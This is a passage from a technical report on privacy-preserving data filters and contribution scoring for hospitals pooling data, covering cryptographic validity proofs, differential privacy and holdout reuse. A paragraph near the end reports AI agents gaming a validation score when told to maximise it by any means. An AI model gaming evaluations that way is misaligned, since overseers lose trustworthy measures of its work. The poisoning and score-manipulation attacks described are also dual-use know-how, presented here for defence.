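|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| 25% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 19.3% |
| 50% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| 75% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 21.2% | 18.9% |

The similarity score ranked the participants correctly with averaging, but with Krum it ranked the two worst participants highest. The Shapley estimate showed no clear order and varied by several points between runs. A hospital could reasonably object to losing money or its place in the coalition over such a score.

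*FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) aims to make participants' scores depend less on the choice of method. The server picks one of five ways of combining updates at random in each round, repeats the whole training many times (30 in the experiments) and averages the scores. The scores varied at most a quarter as much as scores from eight ordinary methods, and their average was closer to the benchmark in 275 of 324 scenarios. But the benchmark was each participant's share of the data, so the test didn't show whether the scores could reveal bad records. Training a model 30 times also takes a lot of computation.

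Members can also manipulate these scores. Gao and colleagues let the lowest-ranked of ten participants add a small batch of artificial images, from categories it lacked, to its real ones. It adjusted these images in each round to suit the current shared model. The participant rose from tenth place to between second and seventh across three image collections and three types of model. A filter that removed unusual updates caught it less often than random guessing would have.

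The effect on the shared model's accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 7.1, which makes it harder to say what the participant did wrong. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues raise the same problem with their own attack, in which a participant tunes its update to increase its score and also improves the model. They suggest that such a participant deserves the higher score. That is reasonable if the coalition pays for a better model, but not if it pays for records of real patients and the hospital has invented some of them.

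The same study also tested an attack meant to lower a rival's score. It worked best when the participants had different kinds of data, which made the rival easier to single out. But the attacker's own score fell even further, and repeating the attack damaged the model enough for ordinary monitoring to detect. Both attacks also assumed that the attacker could see everyone else's updates before sending its own, and that it had some or all of the test data. A hospital that sends records to an enclave can't see what the others send, and it has the test data only if they are public.

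Another trick exploits the many models that Shapley scores require. In federated learning, the members supply their data again for each one. A member's score rises when some of these models perform well and others perform badly, so a dishonest member can improve or spoil its data for each model accordingly. In *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that this raised the member's Shapley score by as much as 210 percent and its leave-one-out score by four orders of magnitude.

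Zheng and colleagues propose an alternative, Truth-Shapley, under which a member does best by using its real data every time. It protects honest members' rewards from a cheating member but does not hide anyone's score. An enclave can prevent this trick more simply by storing each hospital's records once and using the same copy for every model. Releasing only the finished model would hinder both Gao and colleagues' attack and PoisonedFL.

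### Scoring without seeing individual updates

The server can't compute Shapley scores under secure aggregation, because it would need to see the updates that secure aggregation hides. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores that avoid this problem. Each member can construct one model with only its own update and another with everyone's update except its own, then test both and report the results to the server.

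The first score, Fair-Private, averages what a member adds to the starting model and what it adds to everyone else's combined work. The server then rescales the scores so they add up to the total improvement. This method protects each member's update from a curious server, but a member can raise its own score by reporting false results.

Everybody-Else removes that temptation by calculating a member's score only from the others' reports. To score hospital A, it averages the reports of hospitals B and C. Each reports how well the group does without it and how much the group adds to what it achieves alone. A is part of the group in both reports, while B and C are each in only one, so the average reflects A's contribution more than theirs.

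This also makes the result less clear. In an example from the paper, three members improve a model by 3 units in total. A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 and C contributes 2.

| Member | Shapley value | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Under Everybody-Else, A would receive a quarter of the reward despite contributing useless data, and C's share would shrink by the same amount. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for scores that members cannot inflate.

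The rankings were more accurate than this example suggests. The researchers tested nine participants on three collections of medical images and one of ordinary photographs, and compared the rankings with those from true Shapley values. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, Fair-Private scored 0.83 to 0.98, Everybody-Else 0.84 to 0.97 and leave-one-out 0.48 to 0.75. A coalition that only wants to find its weakest member could use either of the new scores with little loss of accuracy, but one that divides money should also look at the size of the scores.

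Under Everybody-Else, a member can still lower the others' scores by reporting poor results. In a test with six participants, one member's reports accounted for up to 31 percent of another's score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median or looking for suspicious reports. They assume that members do not collude. Every member also needs a copy of the test data, so hospitals would have to use public or artificial patient records.

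Both scores reveal whose data is poor, since they are meant to measure that. Secure aggregation hides the updates from the server, but somebody still has to decide who sees the scores. An enclave already holds all the records, so it doesn't need these approximations. Five hospitals form only 32 combinations, so the enclave could calculate exact Shapley values if the coalition could train that many models. It could then send each hospital only its own score. But if the scores add up to a published total, each hospital can subtract its own and learn the others' combined score.

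### Reporting in groups

A common precaution is to publish totals only for groups that meet a minimum size. In the example with the sixth hospital, a minimum of five would have allowed both reports, even though subtracting one from the other isolates a single hospital.

This also works when the groups stay the same size. Suppose five hospitals only publish totals that cover at least four of them, and they publish five totals, each leaving out a different hospital. The totals are 900, 850, 800, 750 and 700 rejected records. Together they count every hospital four times, so the overall number is 4,000 ÷ 4 = 1,000. The hospital missing from the first total therefore had 1,000 − 900 = 100 rejections, and the same subtraction gives the counts for the other four.

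In *FedAttr*, Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) deliberately use this kind of subtraction to enforce data licences. In their experiment, ten participants adapted a language model together under secure aggregation, and three trained on documents they had no right to use. The documents contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that leaves traces in a model. To examine one participant, the server averaged the updates of several random groups of six that included it and subtracted the average for random groups of five that did not, which mostly cancelled out the other participants' updates.

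After five rounds, the method had identified every offender and flagged no innocent participants. It was less reliable when the participants had very different data. In one such test it identified only 67 percent of the offenders, and in a more extreme one it wrongly flagged 11 percent of the innocent participants.

Zhang and colleagues limit what each estimate reveals by rejecting groups in which the other members' updates would nearly cancel out. But the server requests 100 group totals per round, covering only ten participants. Ten suitable totals are enough to solve for ten unknown updates, just as five were enough for the hospitals' rejections, so a server that kept all the totals could calculate every participant's update exactly. The minimum group size would not prevent this, because every request meets it.

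Delaying the reports doesn't prevent subtraction either. If the coalition publishes the five-member rate in March and the six-member rate a year later, the difference is still 1,100 records. A delay helps only if other changes happen in the meantime. If three hospitals join before the next report, an outsider learns their combined rate. Each newcomer can subtract its own records and learn the average of the other two. If only two join, each can work out the other's rate.

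Fixed reporting periods stop anyone from requesting a report just before and just after a particular hospital joins. But they fail if only one hospital joins during the period, and they can fail over a longer time if members come and go. Suppose the coalition reports each quarter's new submissions separately, and everyone knows which hospitals took part. Each report then gives one equation about the members' rejection rates, as each training round did in quality inference. If the rates stay fairly stable and the membership varies enough, someone could estimate every hospital's rate from a few years of reports.

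A safer rule is to put hospitals into groups that never overlap and never change. The coalition could publish one rate for its five founding members, and nothing about newcomers until at least three have joined to form their own group. It should publish a separate rate for each group instead of updating the overall rate whenever a hospital joins. If a hospital leaves, the coalition has to stop reporting on that group or keep counting the hospital's old records, because otherwise readers could again use subtraction to work out a single hospital's rate.

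The drawback is that the coalition may wait years for a third newcomer, and until then its members won't know whether the pool is getting worse. But each hospital can still receive its own rejection rate privately.

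## Checks that use only a public rule and the contributor's own data

Most of the leaks described so far came from filters that kept a secret or compared contributors with one another. A filter that applies a published rule to each contributor's data separately, like the hospitals' age and body-mass checks, does neither, so its verdicts give a contributor no information about anyone else. Cryptographers have built such checks for data that nobody may read, and these don't rely on an enclave.

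### Proving that hidden values follow a rule

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that adds up values from many phones, cars or browsers without revealing any single value. Each client splits its value into shares and sends one to each of a few servers.

Suppose an app counts how many users have each of three medical conditions. A user with the first and third has the values (1, 0, 1). With two servers and arithmetic modulo 101 (where 0 follows 100), the user's phone could send these shares.

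| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for server 1 | 37 | 80 | 5 |
| Share for server 2 | 65 | 21 | 97 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The phone picks the first server's shares at random, and neither server's shares reveal anything on their own. Each server adds up the shares from all users and publishes its sums. Together, the two servers' sums give the number of users with each condition, as long as the modulus is larger than the number of users.

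This simple version relies on the phones to submit valid entries. A phone could split 50 instead of 1, and the app would count 50 patients. Neither server would detect this, because a share of 50 looks like a share of 1. The servers need to check that every entry is 0 or 1 without putting the shares together.

One way to express the rule is x · (x − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1. For 50 the product is 2,450, or 26 modulo 101. The servers can add hidden numbers easily, but multiplying them requires extra messages, so the phone does most of the work:

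1. It constructs a polynomial f whose values at 1, 2 and 3 are the three entries, and a polynomial g whose values there are the entries minus 1. It chooses f(0) and g(0) at random.
2. It multiplies them to get h = f · g. The values of h at 1, 2 and 3 are the three products that should be zero.
3. It sends each server a share of h, f(0) and g(0). The servers can work out their own shares of f and g from these and the entries.
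4. The servers pick a random number r and check that f(r) · g(r) = h(r), which takes only one multiplication of hidden numbers.
5. If the equation holds, they combine their shares of h(1), h(2) and h(3) and accept if all three are zero.

A phone that submits 50 as the third entry has to send a false h, with h(3) = 0 instead of 26. This h differs from f · g, and two different polynomials of this size agree at only a few points. In Prio's version of the test, a false proof passes for at most 7 of the 101 possible values of r, and r is hidden from the phone when it creates the proof. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh mostly used an 87-bit modulus in their measurements, which makes the chance that a false proof passes less than one in 10²⁵.

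Soundness here means that the servers almost always reject an invalid value, however the client cheats. It requires every server to follow the protocol. Privacy means that the servers learn only that the value is valid, and it requires an honest client and at least one honest server. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) points out that the servers learn nothing even from this about an honest client, whose values are always valid.

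The random numbers f(0) and g(0) are essential for privacy. Without them, a dishonest server could add 1 to its share of an entry before the check, so that the servers tested x + 1 instead of x. The test would pass if x were 0 and fail if x were 1, which would reveal the patient's condition to the server. A careless design can therefore let the operator learn private data even from a check that uses a public rule.

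Prio is fast. In tests, a client needed about 26 milliseconds of computing to prepare answers to 434 true-or-false questions. Preparing a submission of 100 small numbers took about 0.11 seconds on a phone and about 0.02 seconds on a workstation. Five servers on two continents handled submissions about one-sixth as fast as a system with no privacy protection. Prio can fit simple linear models, such as one that predicts blood pressure from daily steps, but it was not built to train neural networks.

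### Verdicts that the contributor can predict

A client has to apply the rule to its own data to construct the proof, so it knows the verdict before it submits anything. A dishonest client already knows that its data break the rule, so it learns from the verdict only whether the servers' choice of r happened to let a false proof through, and the servers choose a new r next time.

These checks don't use other contributors' data, so changing another hospital's record doesn't change the probability of any verdict. The privacy loss for that record is therefore ε = 0, even after a hundred verdicts. An attacker who can predict every verdict has one possible verdict history instead of 2^k, so by the counting argument for submission budgets, the verdicts don't improve the attacker's chances.

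A coalition that uses such a rule can let hospital A make as many trial submissions as it likes, or let A run the check on its own computer. But A's verdicts should go only to A, because a published rejection rate would reveal the quality of A's data. The rule must also stay independent of the pool. If the coalition adjusted a published limit every month to fit the latest records, the limit would reveal something about those records.

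### Checking updates with one server

Prio protects privacy only if at least one server is honest, so clients must trust that the servers' owners won't all collude. Federated learning usually has a single server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a single-server system in which the server learns the sum of the clients' model updates but no individual update.

Each client encrypts its update with its own key. The server can add the encrypted updates, and the sum of the keys decrypts the result. Each client splits its key into shares and distributes them among a committee of other clients, so that the server can get the sum without learning any single key. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server only the total.

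Each client also proves that its update is within two limits, one on the largest entry and one on the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Both proofs use the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. In the tests, entries had to lie between −6 and 6. If an entry is 5, then 6² − 5² = 11 = 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². If it is 7, then 6² − 7² = −13, and no squares add up to a negative number. The client proves that suitable squares exist without revealing them. It also proves that the numbers are too small to wrap around the modulus.

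The guarantees assume that the server follows the protocol, although it may try to learn individual updates and may collude with some clients. The main settings use a committee of 512 and allow 5 percent of clients to be corrupt. Corrupt clients may send any messages, but the guarantees also assume that the attacker chose which clients to corrupt before the aggregation began.

In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 seconds for updates of about 1,000 numbers and 55 seconds for updates of about 16,000. About 36 seconds of that was spent waiting for messages. An earlier system with similar guarantees took at least 203 to 341 seconds because it needed more rounds of communication. Each client spent between 1.1 and 15 seconds computing, mostly on the proofs. If that time kept growing in proportion to update size, each client would need about 15 minutes of computing per round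 for a model with a million parameters. Ma and colleagues say very large models are out of scope.

Armadillo doesn't suit five hospitals, because they are too few to fill its committee and a single dishonest hospital would already be 20 percent of the clients. They could instead apply the same limits in an enclave, without Armadillo's cryptography. This would take much less computation because the enclave can read the numbers.

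### What a bound allows

Suppose four honest hospitals propose changes to one model parameter that add up to 0.4. The table shows how hospital A's update affects the average.

| Hospital A sends | Average without a limit | Average if entries must lie between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (its honest update) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| −1 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 200.08 | 0.10 (A rejected) |

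The limit stops A from taking over the model in one round, but A can still reverse the direction of the change by sending −1. It can also push in the same direction every round, as the federated attack PoisonedFL does. If A sent 1 in each of 50 rounds, its updates alone would move the parameter by 10.

A limit on length restricts the update as a whole. An update with 10,000 entries between −1 and 1 can have a length of up to 100. If the coalition limits the length to 10, A can change every entry by 0.1 or 100 entries by 1, but not all 10,000 by 1. The rule doesn't distinguish between harmful and useful updates of the same length.

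*NOMAI* (2026), another system for private federated learning, accepts an update if and only if it passes a rule such as a length limit. It defines correctness by that rule, so a poisoned update within the limit counts as correct.

Such limits still stopped many severe attacks in experiments that Ma and colleagues cite. In another study they cite, a limit at the 90th percentile of honest update lengths almost eliminated backdoor attacks that relied on enlarging the update. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks get past length limits. A limit at the 90th percentile would reject one honest update in ten, but because the limit is public, honest clients can scale their updates down before sending them. The operator should calculate the percentile from earlier or public data so that the limit doesn't depend on the current pool.

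Rules for records have the same weakness. Prio can stop a car from reporting a speed of 100,000 km/h, but not from reporting 80 when it is going 120. For the hospitals, a rule might require every pixel to have a brightness between 0 and 255 and every diagnosis to come from an approved list. A scan with a small bright mark in one corner and a wrong diagnosis from the list satisfies both requirements. A known range is still useful, partly because the certificates against adaptive poisoning depend on one.

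### When the operator rejects an honest contributor

A dishonest Prio server can also alter its share of an honest client's proof so that the check fails, and the other servers can't tell whether the client or the server is to blame. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) gives the example of a poll in which a server knows how some users are likely to vote and excludes them to change the result. It also describes how a dishonest client and a dishonest server can get an invalid value accepted.

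*Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (2020) describes Poplar, a related system with two servers. A dishonest server can disqualify honest clients, but it can't choose them by their hidden values. The honest server can stop the calculation if too many clients are disqualified. This would prevent mass exclusion, but the dishonest server could still remove one particular hospital because it knows who sent each submission.

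Selective rejection can also expose a contributor's data. If the operator rejects everyone except hospital A and a few accomplices, it can subtract the accomplices' values from the published total and learn A's value. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh discuss a version of this attack in which someone blocks the other clients' network connections. They defend against it by delaying publication until enough registered clients have submitted valid data.

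Making the system tolerate dishonest servers would weaken its privacy. If any four of five servers could produce the total when the fifth failed, four dishonest servers could also calculate a "total" for a single client, so privacy would hold only if at most three servers were dishonest.

Biswas and Cormode solve the problem with public commitments, which hide a value but prevent the sender from changing it later. Each client publishes commitments to its shares and proves publicly that its value is 0 or 1. Anyone can combine these commitments, so commitments to 1, 0 and 1 produce a commitment to 2. The servers must publish a total that matches the combined commitment, after allowing for any privacy noise they have committed to. If they leave out a valid client, the total won't match the combined commitment. This protection requires slower cryptography and assumes that attackers have limited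 computing power.

Other systems give contributors different evidence. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds signed acknowledgements and signed evidence of inclusion to restrain a dishonest server. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), clients post signed commitments on a public board where nothing can be deleted. The server must then prove that its calculation covered every valid submission posted before the deadline.

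Evidence of a fault must not reveal other people's data. In Armadillo, a committee member who receives a faulty key share has to prove the fault to the server, and the proof discloses the share. A dishonest client working with the server could copy an honest client's encrypted shares, submit them as its own and provoke complaints that reveal them. With enough shares, they could decrypt the honest client's update. Ma and colleagues prevent this by tying each encrypted share to its sender and round, so a copy is invalid and a complaint about it reveals nothing.

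An enclave makes selective rejection harder because the machine's owner can't read hospital A's records or secretly change either the records or the filter. But the owner can still cut A's connection, delay its submission past the deadline, or restart the enclave from a copy saved before A submitted.

Hospital A could therefore demand two documents signed by the enclave. The first, a receipt, would state the verdict, the version of the rule and a commitment to A's data. Because the rule is public, A could recompute the verdict and show an auditor any error. The second would list the commitments to all the datasets used in training, so A could check whether its own was included. Each commitment should include a random number, because plain fingerprints would let hospitals recognise identical records, as in cloud storage.

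Neither document helps if the owner never delivers A's data to the enclave. A public board would show that A had posted a commitment in time, but not whether A had sent the data. The hospitals could settle disputes over delivery by posting the encrypted records themselves, but this would leave a permanent copy that someone might one day decrypt. These measures are inferred from the systems above, which do not rely on enclaves, and a coalition would need to test them.

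### Publishing the rule or keeping part of it secret

With a public rule, hospital A has no secret to extract, can correct its data locally and can challenge a wrong verdict. The drawback is that a poisoner can also test its data locally until they pass.

Koh and colleagues' attack on a spam classifier supports the second view, because it did far more damage when it was designed with the filter in mind. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an attacker who builds training data so that a model will pass an accuracy audit. In the most extreme case, the model was almost perfectly accurate on the audit data, but its true accuracy was only about 60 percent. It gave a negative decision to nearly everyone outside the audit data while appearing to treat people within it normally.

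However, keeping the rule secret helps only until a contributor infers it from the verdicts. One or two rejections can be enough to find a single threshold, though a complicated boundary takes many more. The attackers in Koh and colleagues' study knew the clean training data as well as the rule, so the results don't isolate the benefit of knowing the rule. Nobody appears to have run the most relevant experiment, which would test the same poisoner against the same filter, once with the rule published and once with the rule secret and a fixed number of verdicts.

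A secret rule also weakens the protection of honest contributors. Prio has a version for operators who want to hide their rule, for example to catch spam. The client can't prove that its data satisfies a rule it doesn't know, so the servers have to evaluate the rule together. Privacy then holds only if the servers follow the protocol, whereas the public version also protects clients from servers that cheat. In an enclave, the hospitals could still verify the code around a secret rule, but A could not recompute the verdict on its own data, which would make a selective rejection harder to prove.

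Lesaignoux and colleagues instead publish the filter's threshold but hide which updates it rejected, and how many, from clients and outside auditors, partly to stop attackers from crafting updates that just pass. A client can't calculate its own verdict because the filter compares each update with the sum of all updates. The average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4 percent. But a client can still look for traces of its update in the new model, as PoisonedFL does, and an honest client whose update is rejected never learns that it has something to fix. The server also sees every update unencrypted.

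Prio keeps a random number, r, secret until the client has submitted its proof. Seeing earlier verdicts, however many, doesn't help anyone guess the next r. For checks that take too much computation to run on every record, an enclave could likewise wait until a contributor has submitted its data and then check a random sample. If 100 of hospital A's 10,000 records broke a public rule, a fresh random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, but a poisoner whose records follow the rule would still pass.

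## Adding noise to the verdict itself

Hospitals can't use a public rule to check whether a submitted record resembles real patients. The filter has to compare the record with everyone else's, and the enclave can protect those other records by adding random noise before it decides. The simplest method adds fresh noise to every verdict and sums the ε values. For 1,000 verdicts with a total ε of 1, each verdict could have an ε of only 0.001, so a count of patients would need noise about 1,000 times as large as for a single verdict. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) explains that, with finer accounting, privacy weakens only with roughly the square root of the number of answers. The noise would still be dozens of times larger than for a single verdict.

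The sparse vector technique needs much less noise when nearly all the answers are the same. Only one kind of answer, such as "reject", uses up the privacy budget, so the noise depends on the number of rejections rather than the number of submissions.

### One charge for all the acceptances

Suppose the hospitals' filter counts how many records in the pool lie close to a submitted record, and accepts the submission if there are at least 30. One existing record can change any such count by at most 1. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a version of the technique that would work like this with a total ε of 1 and one permitted rejection:

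1. At the start, the enclave adds a random number to the threshold of 30. It keeps this noisy threshold secret and uses it for every submission.
2. For each submission, it counts the nearby records and adds a fresh random number to the count.
3. It accepts the submission if the noisy count is at least as high as the noisy threshold.
4. After the first rejection, it stops answering.

The random numbers come from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Its scale is the distance over which the probability falls by a factor of e. If the enclave allows c rejections and one record can change a count by at most Δ, the scales are

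2Δ/ε for the threshold and 4cΔ/ε for each count.

In the example, these are 2 and 4. Together they give the comparison a standard deviation of about 6.3 records.

Privacy loss does not grow with the number of acceptances. Suppose two pools differ in one patient's record, and the first pool produced a series of verdicts. Every count in the second pool is within 1 of the corresponding count in the first, so if the noisy threshold were 1 lower, every submission accepted with the first pool would also be accepted with the second, however many there were. Noise of scale 2 makes the lower threshold less likely by a factor of at most e^(1/2). The privacy loss from all the acceptances together is therefore an ε of 0.5.

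Lowering the threshold makes the rejection harder to reproduce. The rejected submission's count may be 1 higher in the second pool, and the threshold is 1 lower, so the noise on that count may have to be 2 lower to produce the same rejection. With a noise scale of 4, that is less likely by a factor of at most e^(2/4), which uses up the other 0.5. If the enclave allows c rejections, it makes the noise on the counts c times as large, so that each rejection uses 0.5/c.

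Lyu and colleagues also found two ways to reduce the noise. If the guarantee covers adding or removing a record, but not replacing one, all the counts move in the same direction, so half as much noise on the counts is enough. When c is large, allocating more of the budget to the counts than to the threshold also reduces the noise. The table gives the combined standard deviation at ε = 1, calculated from their formulas.

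| Rejections allowed | Standard noise | Reduced noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 17 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 113 | 34 |
| 200 | 1,131 | 295 |

A filter that gave a separate verdict on each of 10,000 records and rejected 2 percent of them would need the amount of noise shown in the last row. The technique therefore suits filters that rarely reject anything.

It also suits submissions that arrive one at a time. Lyu and colleagues found that another method, the exponential mechanism, is more accurate when the enclave has all the submissions at once and only has to pick out the strangest few. That method picks items at random, with probabilities that favour the most extreme.

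### Versions that were not private

The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, and four of them, from lecture notes and research papers, gave less privacy than their designers claimed.

One version published the noisy count after each answer that used privacy budget. That count reveals information about the noisy threshold, and the other answers use no budget only while the threshold stays secret. An enclave that releases a count therefore has to draw new noise for it. Another version did not increase the noise with the number of answers that used budget. Its designers used it to find items that often occur together, with between 50 and 400 such answers, so the ε they claimed was 1 was actually about 38 to 300.

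The other two set no limit on the number of answers that use up privacy budget, and one of them also added noise only to the threshold, leaving the counts exact. Suppose hospital A knows that a patient's record is close to one of two submissions, but not which, and that no other records are near either. One count is then 0 and the other is 1. If the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1, the filter accepts one submission and rejects the other, and A knows for certain that the patient's record is near the accepted one. The noise doesn't prevent this, because the filter compares both counts with the same noisy threshold.

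Even the first paper to point out such errors contained a faulty proof. Lyu and colleagues noticed because the same argument would have shown their own correct version to be wrong. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) calls the privacy proof "notoriously tricky" to write by hand and checks it with a program. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) also has a machine-checked proof, but only for a version in which questions don't depend on earlier answers. Hospital A can base its submissions on earlier verdicts, so the coalition would need a proof that covers adaptive submissions.

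### Honest submissions that fail by chance

Noise sometimes causes a good submission to be rejected. The table shows how often this happens with one permitted rejection and ε = 1.

| Nearby records above the threshold | Rejected, standard noise | Rejected, reduced noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

With a threshold of 30, a record of a common illness with hundreds of neighbours is safe, but noise can cause a record with 35 to be rejected. Records of patients with unusual conditions are likely to be this close to the threshold. The coalition could lower the threshold to protect them, but it would then let in more of the isolated records that the filter exists to catch.

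These mistakes do more harm because the enclave stops after one rejection, and nobody gets another verdict. If hospitals send 100 honest submissions, each with 20 neighbours to spare, the chance that at least one is rejected is about 32 percent with standard noise and at most 1.4 percent with reduced noise.

The operator can't relax this cap for the sake of honest contributors, because the privacy proof depends on it. The enclave can start again with a new noisy threshold, but that adds another 1 to the total ε.

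The coalition could instead count only acceptances against the budget. Honest hospitals would then use it up quickly, and a poisoner could collect unlimited rejections. Counting rejections is better, though the operator still has to limit acceptances to hinder poisoners.

The hospitals also have to decide whether to share one budget. If they do, hospital A can shut the filter down for everyone by submitting a single absurd record. If each hospital instead has its own noisy threshold and its own permitted rejection at ε = 1, the fifth hospital's patients face a total ε of 4 when the other four pool their answers. Giving each hospital an ε of 0.25 brings the total back to 1 but makes the noise four times as large, with a standard deviation of about 25, or 16 with reduced noise. For five hospitals, separate budgets seem worth the extra noise, because one careless member could otherwise stop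 the whole project.

### Protecting a hospital instead of a record

All these figures are for the protection of a single record. A hospital may also want to hide facts about its records as a whole, such as whether it treats many patients with a certain disease. If it has 500 records in the pool, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record weakens to ε = 500 for all of them together, which is no protection.

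To protect the whole hospital at ε = 1, the enclave must allow for all 500 records appearing or disappearing together. Δ becomes 500, the noise scales become 1,000 and 2,000, and the standard deviation rises to about 3,160. An honest record with 20 neighbours above the threshold would fail 49.7 percent of the time. It would need 5,000 above the threshold to lower that rate to 5.4 percent. For a hospital with 10,000 records, the standard deviation would be about 63,000, larger than a whole pool of 50,000 records.

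The enclave could reduce Δ by counting at most m of each hospital's records towards any one total, but no choice of m would make this filter useful for five hospitals at ε = 1. When hospital A makes a submission, only the other four hospitals can contribute to the count, so it can't exceed 4m. The noise has a standard deviation of 6.3m, or 4m in its reduced form, which is at least as large as the highest possible count. In a coalition of 200 clinics, the count could reach 199m with the same noise, and contributor-level protection would be practical.

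Protecting a patient falls between these cases. If no patient has more than 12 scans in the pool, Δ is 12 and the standard deviation is about 76. A coalition of five could tolerate that much noise for common conditions, but its filter would not hide what each member specialises in.

### A held-out set that people can reuse

The best-known test of this idea is in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, where Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) wanted to let researchers consult the same held-out set many times without overfitting to it. Differential privacy helps because answers that barely depend on any one record reveal little about the chance features of a particular sample.

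The Thresholdout program compares a researcher's result on the training data with the same measurement on the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training result, which the researcher already knew. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with fresh noise and takes one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points. A researcher whose model scores 80 percent on the training data and 79 percent on the held-out set would usually see "80 percent" without using any of the budget. If a revised model scores 90 percent on the training data but 81 percent on the held-out set, the program might return 81.6 percent and deduct one unit from the budget. Like the Ladder, the program mostly hides small differences, but it also has a privacy guarantee.

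Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 attributes. The labels were coin tosses, so no model could truly do better than 50 percent. Their simulated researcher selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the best 500. With an ordinary held-out set, the resulting model scored more than 63 percent. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though its accuracy estimates could be off by up to the threshold of four points. When 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, the researcher still found a good model.

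The accompanying theorem guarantees accurate answers to a number of questions that can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the researcher overfits only a limited number of times. The guarantee holds for any strategy, including a deliberate attack. But the constants are so large that answering 1,000 questions with an error of at most ten points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of one unit requires about 1.7 million held-out records. The experiment used much less noise than the proof needs, so its success is evidence about the simulated researcher, not about an attacker.

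The privacy loss also depends on the size of the held-out set. With noise of scale 0.01, each unit of budget adds 0.02 to ε when the set has 10,000 records, but adds 1 when it has 200. A coalition that studies a rare disease would have few records to hold out, so it could allow very few corrections.

Dwork and colleagues describe a second program, SparseValidate, that adds no noise. It answers yes or no, and limits both how many questions can be asked and how many checks can fail. Its guarantee rests on counting the possible series of answers, the same argument given earlier for submission budgets. These limits alone can therefore prevent overfitting, and the reason to add noise is to protect the patients.

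### Recent tests of limited feedback

The closest recent experiments tested other forms of limited feedback, not Thresholdout. In one, AI agents based on Claude developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and learned only whether each new model beat the current best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Honest hospitals might therefore lose little if the filter gave them one bit per trial.

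With 50 submissions, seven improvements and 5,000 held-out cases, their formula limits the error of the final score to 4.7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 200 cases, the limit is more than 23 points. The agents also had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score was more than 10 percent better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

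Feedback on several measures is more dangerous than a single overall score, which changes what participants see only when a submission sets a new record. If the benchmark also reports results by task, many more submissions can be the best at something, and each one that appears reveals more about the hidden test cases. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, measured this on four collections of language-model tests. Their attacker submitted thousands of programs that chose at random between two models for each question, and combined those programs by majority vote.

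| Feedback | Gap between reported and fresh results | Attacker wrongly ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 4.1 points | 49% of trials |
| Task results that no earlier entry beat on every task | 8.4 points | 95% of trials |

The gaps are 90th-percentile values across trials, averaged over the four collections. The attacker made 32,768 submissions on three collections and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than a hospital could make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But they prove that the number of test cases needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of measures, up to a limit, even when the method uses differential privacy. A filter that reported separately on ten diseases would need many more held-out patients than one that gave a single verdict.

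### Sending the same record again

Noise protects the records in the pool, but it can't keep a fixed rule secret from someone who can average many answers. Suppose the coalition hides its threshold to make poisoning harder, and hospital A sends the same record 100 times. If the enclave draws fresh noise of scale 4 for each count, and about half of the answers are rejections, A can estimate the gap between its record's count and the noisy threshold to within about 0.4 of a neighbour. A cap on rejections prevents this, because A would need about 50 rejections.

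The enclave could instead store its verdict on each submission and return the same one whenever A sends that record again. This would stop A from averaging the answers to exact copies. It would also keep an honest hospital from paying twice if its connection fails before the first verdict arrives. But A can get a new noise draw by changing a digit that doesn't affect the count, and each draw gives the attacker another chance, as with random thresholds for duplicates. The private Shapley scores described earlier avoid this by computing every score in a round from the same noisy counts.

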